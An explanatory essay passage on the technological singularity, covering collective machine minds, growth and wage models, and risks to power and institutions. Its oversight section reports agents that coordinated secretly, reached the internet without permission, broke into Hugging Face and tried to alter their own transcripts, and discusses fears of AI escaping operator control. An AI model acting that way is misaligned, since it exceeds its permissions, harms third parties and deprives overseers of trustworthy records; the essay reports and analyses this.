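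Kim and colleagues tested whether the conversation helps by altering the internal activity of a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They located a pattern that becomes active when a speaker expresses surprise, as in "Oh!", and strengthened or weakened it while the model attempted 1,024 number puzzles. In one puzzle, the model has to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which it can do with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8% when they strengthened the pattern and fell to 23.8% when they weakened it.

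In a third experiment, a small model trained on the same kind of puzzle and was rewarded only for correct answers in the right format. Its reasoning still became more conversational. Before the same training, other models learned from worked solutions to a set of problems, written either as a dialogue between several characters or as a monologue.

| Model | Training steps | Accuracy after dialogues | Accuracy after monologues |
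|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 40% | 18% |

This is good evidence that reasoning in the form of an argument helps a small model solve simple puzzles. Evans and colleagues make the stronger claim that conversation "causally accounts for" leading models' advantage on hard problems, but the experiments that could show a cause used much smaller models and mostly easy tasks. Strengthening the surprise pattern also made the model check its work more often, which would help however the reasoning was worded. Kim and colleagues estimate, though, that checking and similar habits explain only about a fifth of the gain.

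Even if the result holds for the largest models, it doesn't show whether there will be one mind or many. All the voices come from one model and one stream of text, and Kim and colleagues take no position on whether they are a group of simulated people or a single mind imagining them. A machine that debates with itself could still be dominant. Vinge expected a strongly superhuman intelligence to be a "Society of Mind", the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's term for a mind made of many interacting parts.

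### Google DeepMind's definition

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. As a rough guide, it should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do so in at most about a tenth of the time. This definition does not require choosing between one mind and many, because one such system may consist of millions of copies that work in parallel.

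This standard is much higher than Good's, which only required a machine to surpass any one person. It also answers the objection that human intelligence is already collective, because it compares the machine with the collective. The report describes four pathways from human-level AI to ASI, which could all run at the same time.

| Pathway | How it would work | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Developers use more computing power, larger models and more data. | How much ability each increase in scale adds |
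| New methods | Researchers replace today's designs or ways of training. | Nobody can forecast breakthroughs. |
| Groups of agents | Many human-level systems coordinate and achieve together what none could alone. | Researchers understand little about how group abilities arise. |
| Recursive improvement | AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. | Progress could explode, fade quickly or do anything in between. |

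Scaling could produce many human-level systems as easily as a single, far more capable one. The report estimates that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, developers could run ten billion copies of a system for every one they can run today, more than the number of people on Earth. Genewein and colleagues argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would be hard to describe as anything less than artificial superintelligence (ASI). In Vinge's terms, each system would be only weakly superhuman.

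Such a crowd could organise itself in different ways. Copies of one system could share a plan and exchange information fast enough for a central planner to direct them all. An AI chief executive might in effect talk to every employee, which no human can do in a large company. Alternatively, specialised agents could compete and trade, with prices coordinating their work. Central planning suits identical copies, but human groups are intelligent partly because their members differ. Nobody yet knows how much a group of near-identical AI systems can gain from working together.

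### The global brain and the Omega Point

Heylighen, one of Chalmers's commentators, thinks that superhuman intelligence can arise only in a self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies, which he calls the *global brain*. This network resembles the society that Evans and colleagues describe, but the name also implies that the network as a whole thinks. Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines, which raises the question of whether they would remain human. He also expects the intelligence of this merged civilisation to spread outwards until the universe "wakes up".

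A network can use more knowledge than any of its members has without being an agent itself. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare AI models with markets, states and bureaucracies. A market price sums up what many buyers and sellers know, but the market has no wishes of its own. Anyone who calls the internet a brain has to show that it does more than combine people's knowledge, for example that it pursues aims that are not simply those of its users.

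The French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955) described a union of minds long before the internet. He thought evolution had produced ever more complex nervous systems and then, with humans, a layer of thought around the planet, which he called the *noosphere*. Because the Earth is finite, a growing population can't keep spreading out, so people come into ever closer contact. He believed their minds would converge at the end of time on what he named the *Omega Point*, which he identified with Christ.

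Teilhard insisted that people should read *The Phenomenon of Man*, which was published after his death, as a scientific treatise. But the convergence it describes depends on a spiritual "radial energy" that physicists have no way to measure. The physicist Frank Tipler later tried to base the Omega Point on cosmology. His version requires the universe to collapse to a single point, but most evidence since 1998 suggests that its expansion is speeding up.

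Teilhard's Omega Point is a forerunner of Kurzweil's merged civilisation. Unlike the modern candidates, it does not have to be built, because Teilhard believed that it already exists and draws minds towards it. He also believed that people would become more fully themselves in the union, whereas Vinge expected the borders between selves to blur. Kurzweil writes that evolution moves towards people's idea of God without ever reaching it. The modern versions do resemble religious ideas, but the resemblance is not evidence for or against forecasts about machines.

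### What would make a collective one being

Genewein and colleagues borrow the idea of a *group agent* from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. A group agent has beliefs and aims distinct from those of its members. A company, for example, can pursue a merger that most of its staff oppose. Shared goals, shared memory and central control all make a group more like a single agent, but none is enough alone to make it one.

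Sharing goals, information or a controller is not enough to make many AI systems a single being. Two allied armies can pursue the same victory and remain separate, and copies of the same AI model may not even share goals. If one copy bargains for a buyer and another for the seller, the first will seek a lower price and the second a higher one. Many people can use the same library without becoming one person, and someone with severe memory loss is still one person. Soldiers under the control of one general still have their own minds.

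| Candidate | Shared goals | Shared memory | Central control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant machine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copies of one model that serve different users | Only in part | What the model learned before copying | The company that runs them can stop them |
| A fully automated company | Yes | As far as its records go | Usually |
| A market of specialised agents | No | Mostly through prices | No |
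| A global brain | Disputed | Large but scattered | No |

The economist Glen Weyl would add *common knowledge*, which Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025) describes as central to his idea of superintelligence. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. In "The Emperor's New Clothes", everybody can see that the emperor is naked, but each person doesn't learn that the others see it too until a child laughs. After that the crowd can act together, which separate observers with the same information could not easily do.

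Vinge suggested that the speed of communication might help distinguish self from others. Two minds that exchanged only occasional messages would stay separate, but they would come close to being one mind if they began to share nearly everything they thought. On this view, the degree of unity can change within a day. It can vary far more among AI systems than among people, because AI systems can share complete memories and even the raw signals from which they learn.

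Which test matters depends on why someone asks. The links between the collective's parts matter most to a person who wonders whether it has experiences of its own. Control matters more to an official who has to bargain with it or shut it down, and the absence of a leader may make that job harder. Separate systems can also start to cooperate without being asked, as about 1,200 OpenAI agents did in July 2026.

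### How the being relates to the event

For Vinge, the superhuman mind sets off runaway progress. In Yudkowsky's account, an AI just good enough to reprogram itself can set it off, and the superhuman mind is the result. The being is either the cause of the event or its result, so calling the singularity a being doesn't conflict with calling it an event.

The two senses can apply separately. If a society became superhuman gradually, the way a city grows, observers could agree that it had become superhuman without agreeing on when. A laboratory could also switch on a superhuman mind on a known date, but no runaway would follow if that mind was too expensive to copy or improve.

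Whether people expect one being or many also affects how they prepare. Someone who expects a single machine will try to give it the right goals, or to prevent anyone from building it. Evans and colleagues want more work on rules and roles for agents, like those of a court, where the judge's role stays the same whoever fills it. They worry that fear of a single mind leads to policies against a technology that may never exist.

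## What it would do to growth, work and wages

More intelligent machines would not automatically make an economy grow faster. The Stanford economist Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet US income per person kept growing at about 2% a year over that period (summarised in Conversable Economist, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, 2026). Growth has averaged that rate since 1870, even as electric light, the car, antibiotics and the internet arrived. Over thousands of years, though, growth has sped up enormously. Economists disagree about whether AI would bring another such acceleration or, like earlier inventions, help sustain growth of about 2%.

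### Growth over the very long run

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation for the long acceleration, which Sandberg sets out. Output Y depends on technology A and the number of people L:

Y = Y₀(AL)^(1−α)

The constant α lies between 0 and 1, so doubling the population less than doubles output, as one would expect when land is limited. Kremer then assumed that population grows until income per person is back at subsistence level. That makes population proportional to A^((1−α)/α). If α is 1/3, for example, twice as much technology feeds four times as many people. He also assumed that more people have more ideas and build on the ideas they already have, so technology grows at the percentage rate BL, where B is a constant. Together these assumptions give

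dL/dt = [B(1 − α)/α]L²

This is the growth equation with p = 2, almost exactly the exponent that von Foerster found in his population data. Kremer checked the prediction against history and found that the growth rate of population had been roughly proportional to its size.

The loop broke in the twentieth century, when people had fewer children as they grew richer, so extra output no longer led to more inventors. AI could restore it, because an economy can use extra output to buy more chips to run artificial researchers.

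Hanson instead fitted the same long record, two million years of estimated world output, with three exponential curves, which fitted better than a hyperbola. The curves represent hunting, farming and industry, with doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. In this account, the growth rate is steady within each era, then jumps by a factor of a hundred or more in less time than the old economy took to double. If each era lasts for a similar number of doublings, the next jump would come some time this century. A jump as large as either of the last two would make world output double every nine to sixteen days.

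That figure is based on two earlier jumps, and the estimates of prehistoric output behind them are very rough. The doubling time of 6.3 years is also odd, since it implies growth of nearly 12% a year, far more than the world economy manages today. But if Hanson is right about the pattern, growth stays steady before a jump and gives no warning of it, so the long run of 2% growth is weak evidence against another jump.

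### How replacing labour could speed growth up

Economists usually treat production as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. In the simplest model, which Joseph Zeira published in 1998, machines do a share m of the tasks and technology improves at a rate g. In the long run, output per person grows at g/(1 − m). If g is 1% a year, output per person grows by 1.5% a year when machines do a third of the tasks, 3% when they do two-thirds and 10% when they do nine-tenths. Automation raises growth because people can invest part of any extra output in more machines, but they can't use it to produce more workers. As m approaches 1, the growth rate rises without limit.

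If machines also do research, growth can become singular, meaning that output reaches infinity in a finite time, even with a fixed population. Sandberg describes a model in which research uses equipment as well as people. Growth becomes singular in this model if the exponents on equipment and existing technology add up to more than 1, even if neither exceeds 1 alone.

Zeira's formula doesn't fit the historical record well. Aghion, Jones and Jones observe in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that machines have been taking over tasks for at least 200 years. By the formula, growth and the share of income that goes to the owners of capital should both have risen, but for most of the twentieth century neither did. One possible reason is that people invented new tasks for themselves as fast as they handed over old ones. The paper explores another, based on the economist William Baumol's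 1967 observation that industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy. When farming became much more productive, for example, food became cheap and people spent most of the savings on other things. Growth then depends on the parts of the economy that are essential and hard to improve.

### One free task and one unchanged

The argument depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily an economy switches to whatever has become cheaper. If the elasticity is below 1, spending on a task falls as the task gets cheaper, and no amount of one task can make up for a lack of another. Jones calls such tasks "weak links". The idea comes from another of Kremer's 1993 models, which he named after the rubber O-rings whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

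Take an economy with two tasks. The first is the work people do at a computer, which earns a third of all income, and the second is everything else. With an elasticity of one half, total output Y is given by

1/Y = (1/3)/X₁ + (2/3)/X₂

where X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of each task, both 1 at the start. If AI doubles X₁, output rises to 1.2. If AI multiplies it by ten, output rises to 1.43. If computer work becomes free and unlimited, the first term disappears and output is 1.5. An infinite improvement in a third of the economy therefore yields a gain of one half, because X₂ has not changed.

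*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the general formula. If work that earns a share s of income becomes free, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity. The table shows the result for software (about 2% of US output), computer work, and work that earns 95% of income.

| Elasticity σ | Software is free (2%) | Computer work is free (one-third) | Nearly all work is free (95%) |
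|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.007 | 1.14 | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8,000 |
| 1 | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity (σ) of 0.3, which gives the well-known figure from Jones's article, a 19% gain from free computer work. The result depends more on σ than on anything else in the calculation, and nobody has measured σ for tasks that AI might do.

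Apart from weak links, the 19% is also low because "nothing else changes" means that the people who used to work at computers now produce nothing. On Jones and Tonetti's figures, computer work earns about half of all pay. If those people moved to the remaining jobs and did them as well as anyone, the number of people in such jobs would double, and the same formula would give a gain of about 48%. Many of them would be less capable in jobs such as nursing or electrical work, at least at first, so the true figure is probably between 19% and 48%.

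### Slow acceleration

Over decades, machines would also take over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US private business had automated no more tasks after 1950, it would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth through 2023. The gain came mainly from moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster.

They then run the process forward, with machines helping to produce the ideas that improve machines. If automation continues as it has across private business, growth rises slowly to 2.5% a year by 2075, and in 2060 incomes are only 13% above the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person.

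In the slower version, Jones and Tonetti also varied how many tasks machines can do in the very long run, from all of them to all but 3%. The paths look the same for about 75 years, so people living through that period could not tell from growth figures which one they were on. The paths then diverge, and growth explodes in one but falls towards 0.5% in another.

The evidence is fragile. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to identify which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what the tool reported, their estimate of the gap between machines' and people's annual rates of improvement could fall from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. The faster version also starts from growth of 4.2% a year, twice the actual rate.

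### Nordhaus's six tests

A decade earlier, the Yale economist William Nordhaus had looked for signs of a coming singularity in US data in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). He started from a model with the opposite assumption about substitution. In it, labour is fixed, computers and other information capital become 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1.25. The growth rate rises slowly for decades, then becomes extremely high after about 70 years.

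A real economy on that path should show faster productivity growth, a rising share of income for capital, ever faster falls in the price of capital goods, a steep rise in capital relative to output, a growing share of information technology within capital, and accelerating wages. Hanson noted in the Overcoming Bias post *Failed Singularity Model* that the data contradicted four of these six predictions. Productivity growth, for example, had declined slightly since 1949.

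Capital's share of income rose by close to half a percentage point a year after 2000. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year when that share reaches 80%, which at that pace would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. Nordhaus also found that from 1929 to 2012, the goods whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, as Baumol would expect, but this slowed growth by only about 0.1% a year. After 1990 the pattern seemed to reverse, though too weakly to be sure.

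The data behind these results end in 2014 at the latest. Jones and Tonetti's figures allow a rough update of the most favourable test. Capital's share in private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, or about 0.4 percentage points a year, so the trend has continued without speeding up. At that pace, the share would reach 80% around 2120.

The supply of computing power for AI has changed far more, doubling every seven months since 2022, which means it more than triples each year. Nordhaus's tests would detect this only once it affected income and prices across the country. His model also holds the pace of innovation constant, so it leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up research. The tests were a reasonable way to show that no economic singularity was under way in 2014, but they could easily miss a feedback loop still confined to a few companies.

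### A model that explodes within six years

Research is at the centre of *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, which Tom Davidson wrote with the economists Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek. Their starting point is an economy in which ideas get harder to find and people do the research. More output pays for more machines, and more machines produce more output, but each extra machine adds less than the last, so growth settles at a steady rate. AI strengthens two kinds of feedback:

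- *Technological feedback* runs between fields of research. Better AI software helps engineers design chips, for instance, and better chips let software researchers run more experiments.
- *Economic feedback* runs through money. Higher output pays for more computing power, which does more research and more ordinary work.

Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the two together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues express this condition in money: each dollar spent on running AI must eventually produce more than a dollar of output. In their model, whether it does depends on labour's share of the economy, how fast returns to research diminish in each field, and the share of tasks that AI does.

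Using published estimates for the first two, they find that AI would have to automate 13% of tasks in every sector to bring on explosive growth. At 8%, long-run growth only doubles. The difference is so large because feedback compounds. If every 1% of extra output leads to another 0.5%, the total comes to 2%. If it leads to another 0.9%, the total is 10%, and if it leads to a full 1%, the total has no limit. Automating a task in computer hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because past hardware research ran into diminishing returns much more slowly than other research.

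In the best-known simulation, which uses recent trends in AI progress, a singularity occurs within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks everywhere else. The simulation assumes this level of automation, so it is not a forecast that a singularity will happen by 2032.

The 13% threshold and the six years both depend on an elasticity of 1 between tasks. In the two-task example, that is the value at which output becomes infinite as soon as any task is free. Davidson and his co-authors say that this assumption rules out bottlenecks, which they consider important. With an elasticity below 1, additional AI workers add less and less, and the acceleration fades. They show that growth can still explode if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. Growth explodes in Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry version for the same reason, so the two papers differ less in theory than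 in how soon AI takes over the last human tasks.

Ord's point about generation times applies to this singularity too, because part of the loop runs through new chip factories. Davidson and his co-authors themselves note that an economy only slightly past the threshold might take many decades to blow up. (Korinek now works at Anthropic's research institute, though he did this research at the University of Virginia.)

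### Wages when machines can do the work

Workers receive roughly two-thirds of US income, so most people benefit from growth mainly through their wages. Whether that would continue after a singularity depends on what work machines still could not do.

In a 1998 model by Hanson, which Sandberg summarises, cheaper computers raise wages as long as computers only help people work. Once AI is cheap enough to replace people, wages fall along with the price of computers, while the economy as a whole doubles every few months. If a machine able to do a lawyer's job cost $100,000 a year and the price halved every two years, then ten years later no client would pay a human lawyer more than about $3,000 a year for the same work.

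Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe a race between automation and the build-up of capital. If machines master harder tasks slowly enough, people always have valuable work left to do, and wages can rise forever. If human tasks have a maximum difficulty and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages may start to fall earlier if automation pushes more people into the remaining jobs than the economy has the capital to equip.

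In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that everything growth depends on will be automated. He argues that some people would still work, doing things that are nice to have done but not essential. Their pay would settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. Labour's share of income would shrink towards zero because the stock of computers would keep growing while the number of people did not.

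Wages can rise even as labor's share of income falls. In Nordhaus's simulation, capital ends up with nearly all income, yet wages are growing by 200% a year by year 80. Machines in the simulation are imperfect substitutes for workers, so adding more machines makes each worker more valuable.

| What machines can do | Labour's share of income | Wages in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except a fixed set of essential tasks | Rises towards all of it | High, but growing only as fast as people improve |
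| More tasks each year, but never the last ones | Stays well above half | Rise with output |
| Replace people easily, but not perfectly | Falls towards zero | Rise very fast |
| Everything people can do, ever more cheaply | Falls towards zero | Follow the cost of computing |

Workers get the largest share of income where machines fail at something essential, which is also where growth ends up slowest.

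If wages stop mattering, income depends on what people own. In Hanson's model, average human income would rise only if people kept their share of the capital. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that ownership would become steadily more concentrated. At present, owners of large fortunes need workers to put their capital to use, and competition for those workers means paying out part of the gains as wages. If machines could run themselves, owners would no longer have to share the gains this way, and those who saved the most would pull ahead. At a return of 20% a year, a family that reinvests nine-tenths of its income grows its wealth by 18% a year, while one that reinvests half grows it by 10%. If they start with equal wealth, the first family has about four times as much as the second after twenty years. Trammell and Patel propose a heavy tax on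 capital, applied worldwide so that owners can't avoid it by moving their capital.

This conclusion is hard to avoid if machines can replace everyone and governments do nothing. But people without capital would not necessarily be poor, because a small tax on an enormous economy could support them well if they had the political power to impose it.

### Jobs and the pace of adoption

Jones and Tonetti note that software and simple robots already do most of the work that typists, lift operators and travel agents once did. Customer service could be next. If chatbots take over much of it, Korinek and Suh's model suggests that pay could fall as displaced workers crowd into the remaining jobs.

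Even large gains in a small industry barely change national figures. The technical workers METR surveyed thought AI had raised the value of their work by 40% to 100%. But even if the whole software industry doubled its output, total output would rise by only about 1% under the two-task formula with an elasticity of one half. Forecasts published in 2024 were also modest. Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of his inputs and got 0.7. AI has improved a great deal since then, so both forecasts may be too low.

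Firms are slow to adopt AI partly because it is not reliable enough. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a 20-step job without a mistake only about 36% of the time, so a firm still needs somebody to check the work, which can take nearly as long as doing it. Much of a job also consists of deciding what to do. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of inverting matrices, which computers do very quickly, though people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

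Firms also have to reorganise before they benefit much from a new technology. Edison was experimenting with electric light in the 1870s, but electricity took about fifty years to transform factories. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and left everything else in place. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work. AI may spread faster, because it arrives over the internet and can help with its own installation, but it can't change union contracts, licensing rules or managers' habits by itself.

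Jones warns that weak links may delay the benefits of AI without delaying the dangers. Nearly all of an economy's links must improve before growth takes off, but an attacker can do harm by breaking just one. An AI that is superhuman only at programming would add little to output, but it could still help a criminal bring down a payment system.

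## What it would do to power and institutions

Attackers can do more harm when defenders have had less time to prepare, and Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to shorten that time. They think it could also weaken human oversight of AI systems and the checks that keep any one group from taking power, though it could bring medical cures and other benefits years or decades sooner. Some writers expect people to lose influence even without an intelligence explosion, as institutions gradually stop needing them. Others expect AI to spread slowly enough for society to adjust.

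### Threats that move faster than defences

If research sped up, more would happen while governments deliberate. If AI progressed ten times as fast as it does now, a law that took two years to pass would come into force after what would now be twenty years of progress.

The delay does most damage where AI speeds up an attack more than the defence against it. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could help design both, but a virus copies and spreads itself, whereas people have to make, distribute and administer a vaccine. The mismatch would be worse if models that can help design a virus arrived before developers had good safeguards against misuse. In cybersecurity, attack and defence are both largely software and could speed up together, though a hospital's staff would still have to install the updates.

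Many of the benefits also depend on the physical world. Chan and colleagues mention cures and factories that build things atom by atom, but they accept that even AI that generally surpassed people might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time. These delays would also hold back any weapon that needed a new factory, but they would do little to slow a computer virus or an already released biological virus. Some of the dangers could therefore arrive well before the cures.

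### Weaker oversight of AI systems

When AI does more of the research, people make fewer of the decisions, so they have fewer chances to notice a problem and lose the expertise to fix it. A system whose goals differed from its developers' could then build the same flaw into its successor. Developers can use other AI systems as overseers, but nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how oversight can fail. OpenAI had assigned about 1,200 agents to work on security tests in isolation from one another. Agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face to obtain private information and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The tampering is most worrying because people rely on transcripts to find out what agents have done. OpenAI could still shut these agents down, but Chan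 and colleagues fear that more capable systems might keep running outside their operators' computers, in networks that are hard to contain, and might in the extreme case marginalise humanity or wipe it out.

Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. As far as anyone knows, most of these incidents caused no real-world harm. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks the models carried out, but it is far more than a small team could examine by hand.

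### Checks that depend on rough equality

Courts, rival parties, competing companies and foreign states can restrain one another only while none of them is vastly more intelligent than the rest. An intelligence explosion could end that balance between countries by turning a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. If growth is faster than exponential, a country that stays the same number of months ahead has a growing lead in ability. A rival that expected this might attack, or threaten to, while it still could, so the expectation of an explosion could start a war even if no explosion was coming.

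Within a country, a group with secret access to a much stronger model could use it to manipulate key decision-makers. In the longer term, automation would reduce the number of people whose cooperation a would-be dictator needs.

The spread of technology works against such concentrations of power. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that openly available models are about four months behind the best closed ones. That gap would matter more if progress sped up, because at ten times today's pace, four months would bring more than three years of progress at the current rate.

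Evans and colleagues propose that institutions use AI to restrain AI. A labour department's system could look for discrimination in a company's hiring software, and the courts' system could examine whether the government's automated risk assessments were constitutional. Without such tools, they argue, financial regulators would have to rely on business graduates with spreadsheets to catch collusion between AI trading systems. The idea extends the constitutional principle of checks and balances, but it works only if the systems are about equally capable and fail independently. If one company supplied both the government and the courts, a single flaw could disable the check.

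### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control of their institutions without any sudden jump in AI's abilities. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people influence institutions by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also by doing work that institutions can't manage without. The influence that comes from work is easy to overlook because people have had it in every society so far.

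Governments funded by taxes on people's work have a reason to educate and listen to them. *Rentier states*, which are funded mainly by oil or similar income, depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Taxes on AI companies' profits could put many more governments in that position. The comparison suggests that democracy would be at greater risk in countries with weak institutions. It would not necessarily collapse, since Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

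Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Autonomous weapons might remove that limit on the dictator's power, and AI surveillance could identify a protest before it grew. Officials and judges also have some discretion in applying the law. If AI drafted and interpreted laws, they could become too complicated for anyone to follow without its help. Vinge quoted the engineer Eric Drexler's remark that, with advanced nanotechnology, governments might "simply decide that they no longer need citizens".

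People could lose power to machines without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a state that keeps people in its army may fall behind rivals that automate theirs. Students have less reason to train for work they expect machines to take over, which makes people less able to compete with the machines.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people may live well but no longer control events, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. They compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and reach more people, but their cultures have little influence over the states they live in. Absolute disempowerment could follow if AI systems outbid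 people for land and energy.

The obvious remedies can shift the problem from one institution to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. A tax on capital could prevent poverty, but it would not by itself restore the influence people had as workers. Owning shares may not preserve people's influence either. England's landed aristocracy started the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but still lost power to industrialists.

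Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence, for example by tracking AI's share of the economy and how complicated laws have become. They would also require human oversight of critical decisions, tax AI revenue progressively, and develop AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more the limits cost, the more companies gain by getting around them. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

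Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People react to expectations as well as events, as when customers withdraw their money because of a rumour that their bank will fail. Some people may grow attached to AI systems and defend them, while others may resent them as a threat to their freedom. Governments will react differently too, so a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely.

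Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for a break in society caused by people expecting the technological singularity. This event could happen before the technological singularity. If people reacted strongly enough, they would keep the prediction of a technological singularity from coming true.

Kulveit and colleagues underestimate resistance, but that doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička accepts that an uprising can strengthen the existing order if the authorities suppress it, and AI could make suppression easier. Timing may therefore matter more than the strength of public feeling, because people have much more influence while the economy and the army still need them.

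### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect people to have decades to adjust. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, describes AI as a tool that people can keep under control and that will change society as fast as organisations can change. A normal technology can still be important, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

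"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing a method, developing products from it, and the slow process by which people and companies learn to use those products. Safety is one cause of delay. Epic, a hospital software company, developed a tool to predict sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had in effect been given the answer. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because each round of learning on real roads had to be safe, whereas the program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself.

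Early figures on generative AI supported their view. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. AI use has grown a great deal since, so these figures are a poor guide to current use.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that a superintelligence would necessarily take control. They focus on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and argue that people can limit how much of it a system gets. Engineers can already, for example, give a program access only to what it needs, make its actions reversible, and shut it down automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right about persuasion, a secret model would be less useful to a plotter than Chan and colleagues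 fear.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in "AI as Normal Technology", are less worried than most about races between companies. They point to self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo overtook Cruise and Uber, whose poor safety records contributed to their failure. But their analysis excludes military AI, where a race between states would matter most.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes that advanced AI would spread slowly and that control would be enough without alignment. Its case is strongest inside AI companies, which can use a new model for research almost as soon as they have built it. Narayanan and Kapoor expected automation of AI research to increase gradually, but at Anthropic it rose steeply within a few months of 2026. They could reply that faster research has little effect until people outside the laboratory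 use the results.

That reply does not cover attackers, because a criminal doesn't have to reorganise a company before using a new model. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) acknowledges this gap and proposes resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks and recover from them. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, pay people to report security flaws, and help schools, hospitals and power grids test their own defences with AI.

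Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to *nonproliferation*, the attempt to keep dangerous models from people who would misuse them. Controls on nuclear weapons work to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent, and that restrictions would gain only a few months while giving governments ever more power over research and putting much of the burden on companies that had done no harm. But they concede that the United States government is bad at the patient, cooperative work that resilience requires.

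Resilience is worth having however fast AI develops, but it takes time to build. Hospitals, for example, will not replace their old computers any faster if AI research speeds up. In that case, a few extra months might be very valuable if governments and companies used them to prepare.

### Whether competition makes it unstoppable

In his 1993 essay, Vinge argued that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He thought that even if every government was terrified of it, the economic, military and artistic advantages of automation would be so great that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first. He expected competition to defeat attempts to build obedience into machines too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than an unrestricted one.

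He still thought people could influence how the singularity happened. Small actions could set it off, and the people who took them could choose some of the starting conditions, though they might not know which choices would help. The historian Alex Roland, whom Jedlička cites, goes further, arguing that a new technology creates a possibility but people decide whether to pursue it. Anthropic's 2026 report *When AI builds itself* also describes recursive self-improvement as "not inevitable", but warns that it could arrive before most institutions are ready.

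Regulation has sometimes stopped companies from competing at the expense of safety. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that American meatpacking and steamboat companies once neglected safety because other people bore the costs, and that this kind of competition ends when regulation makes companies pay those costs. But such rules made existing products and workplaces safer, while slowing AI would mean holding back the technology itself, which is harder.

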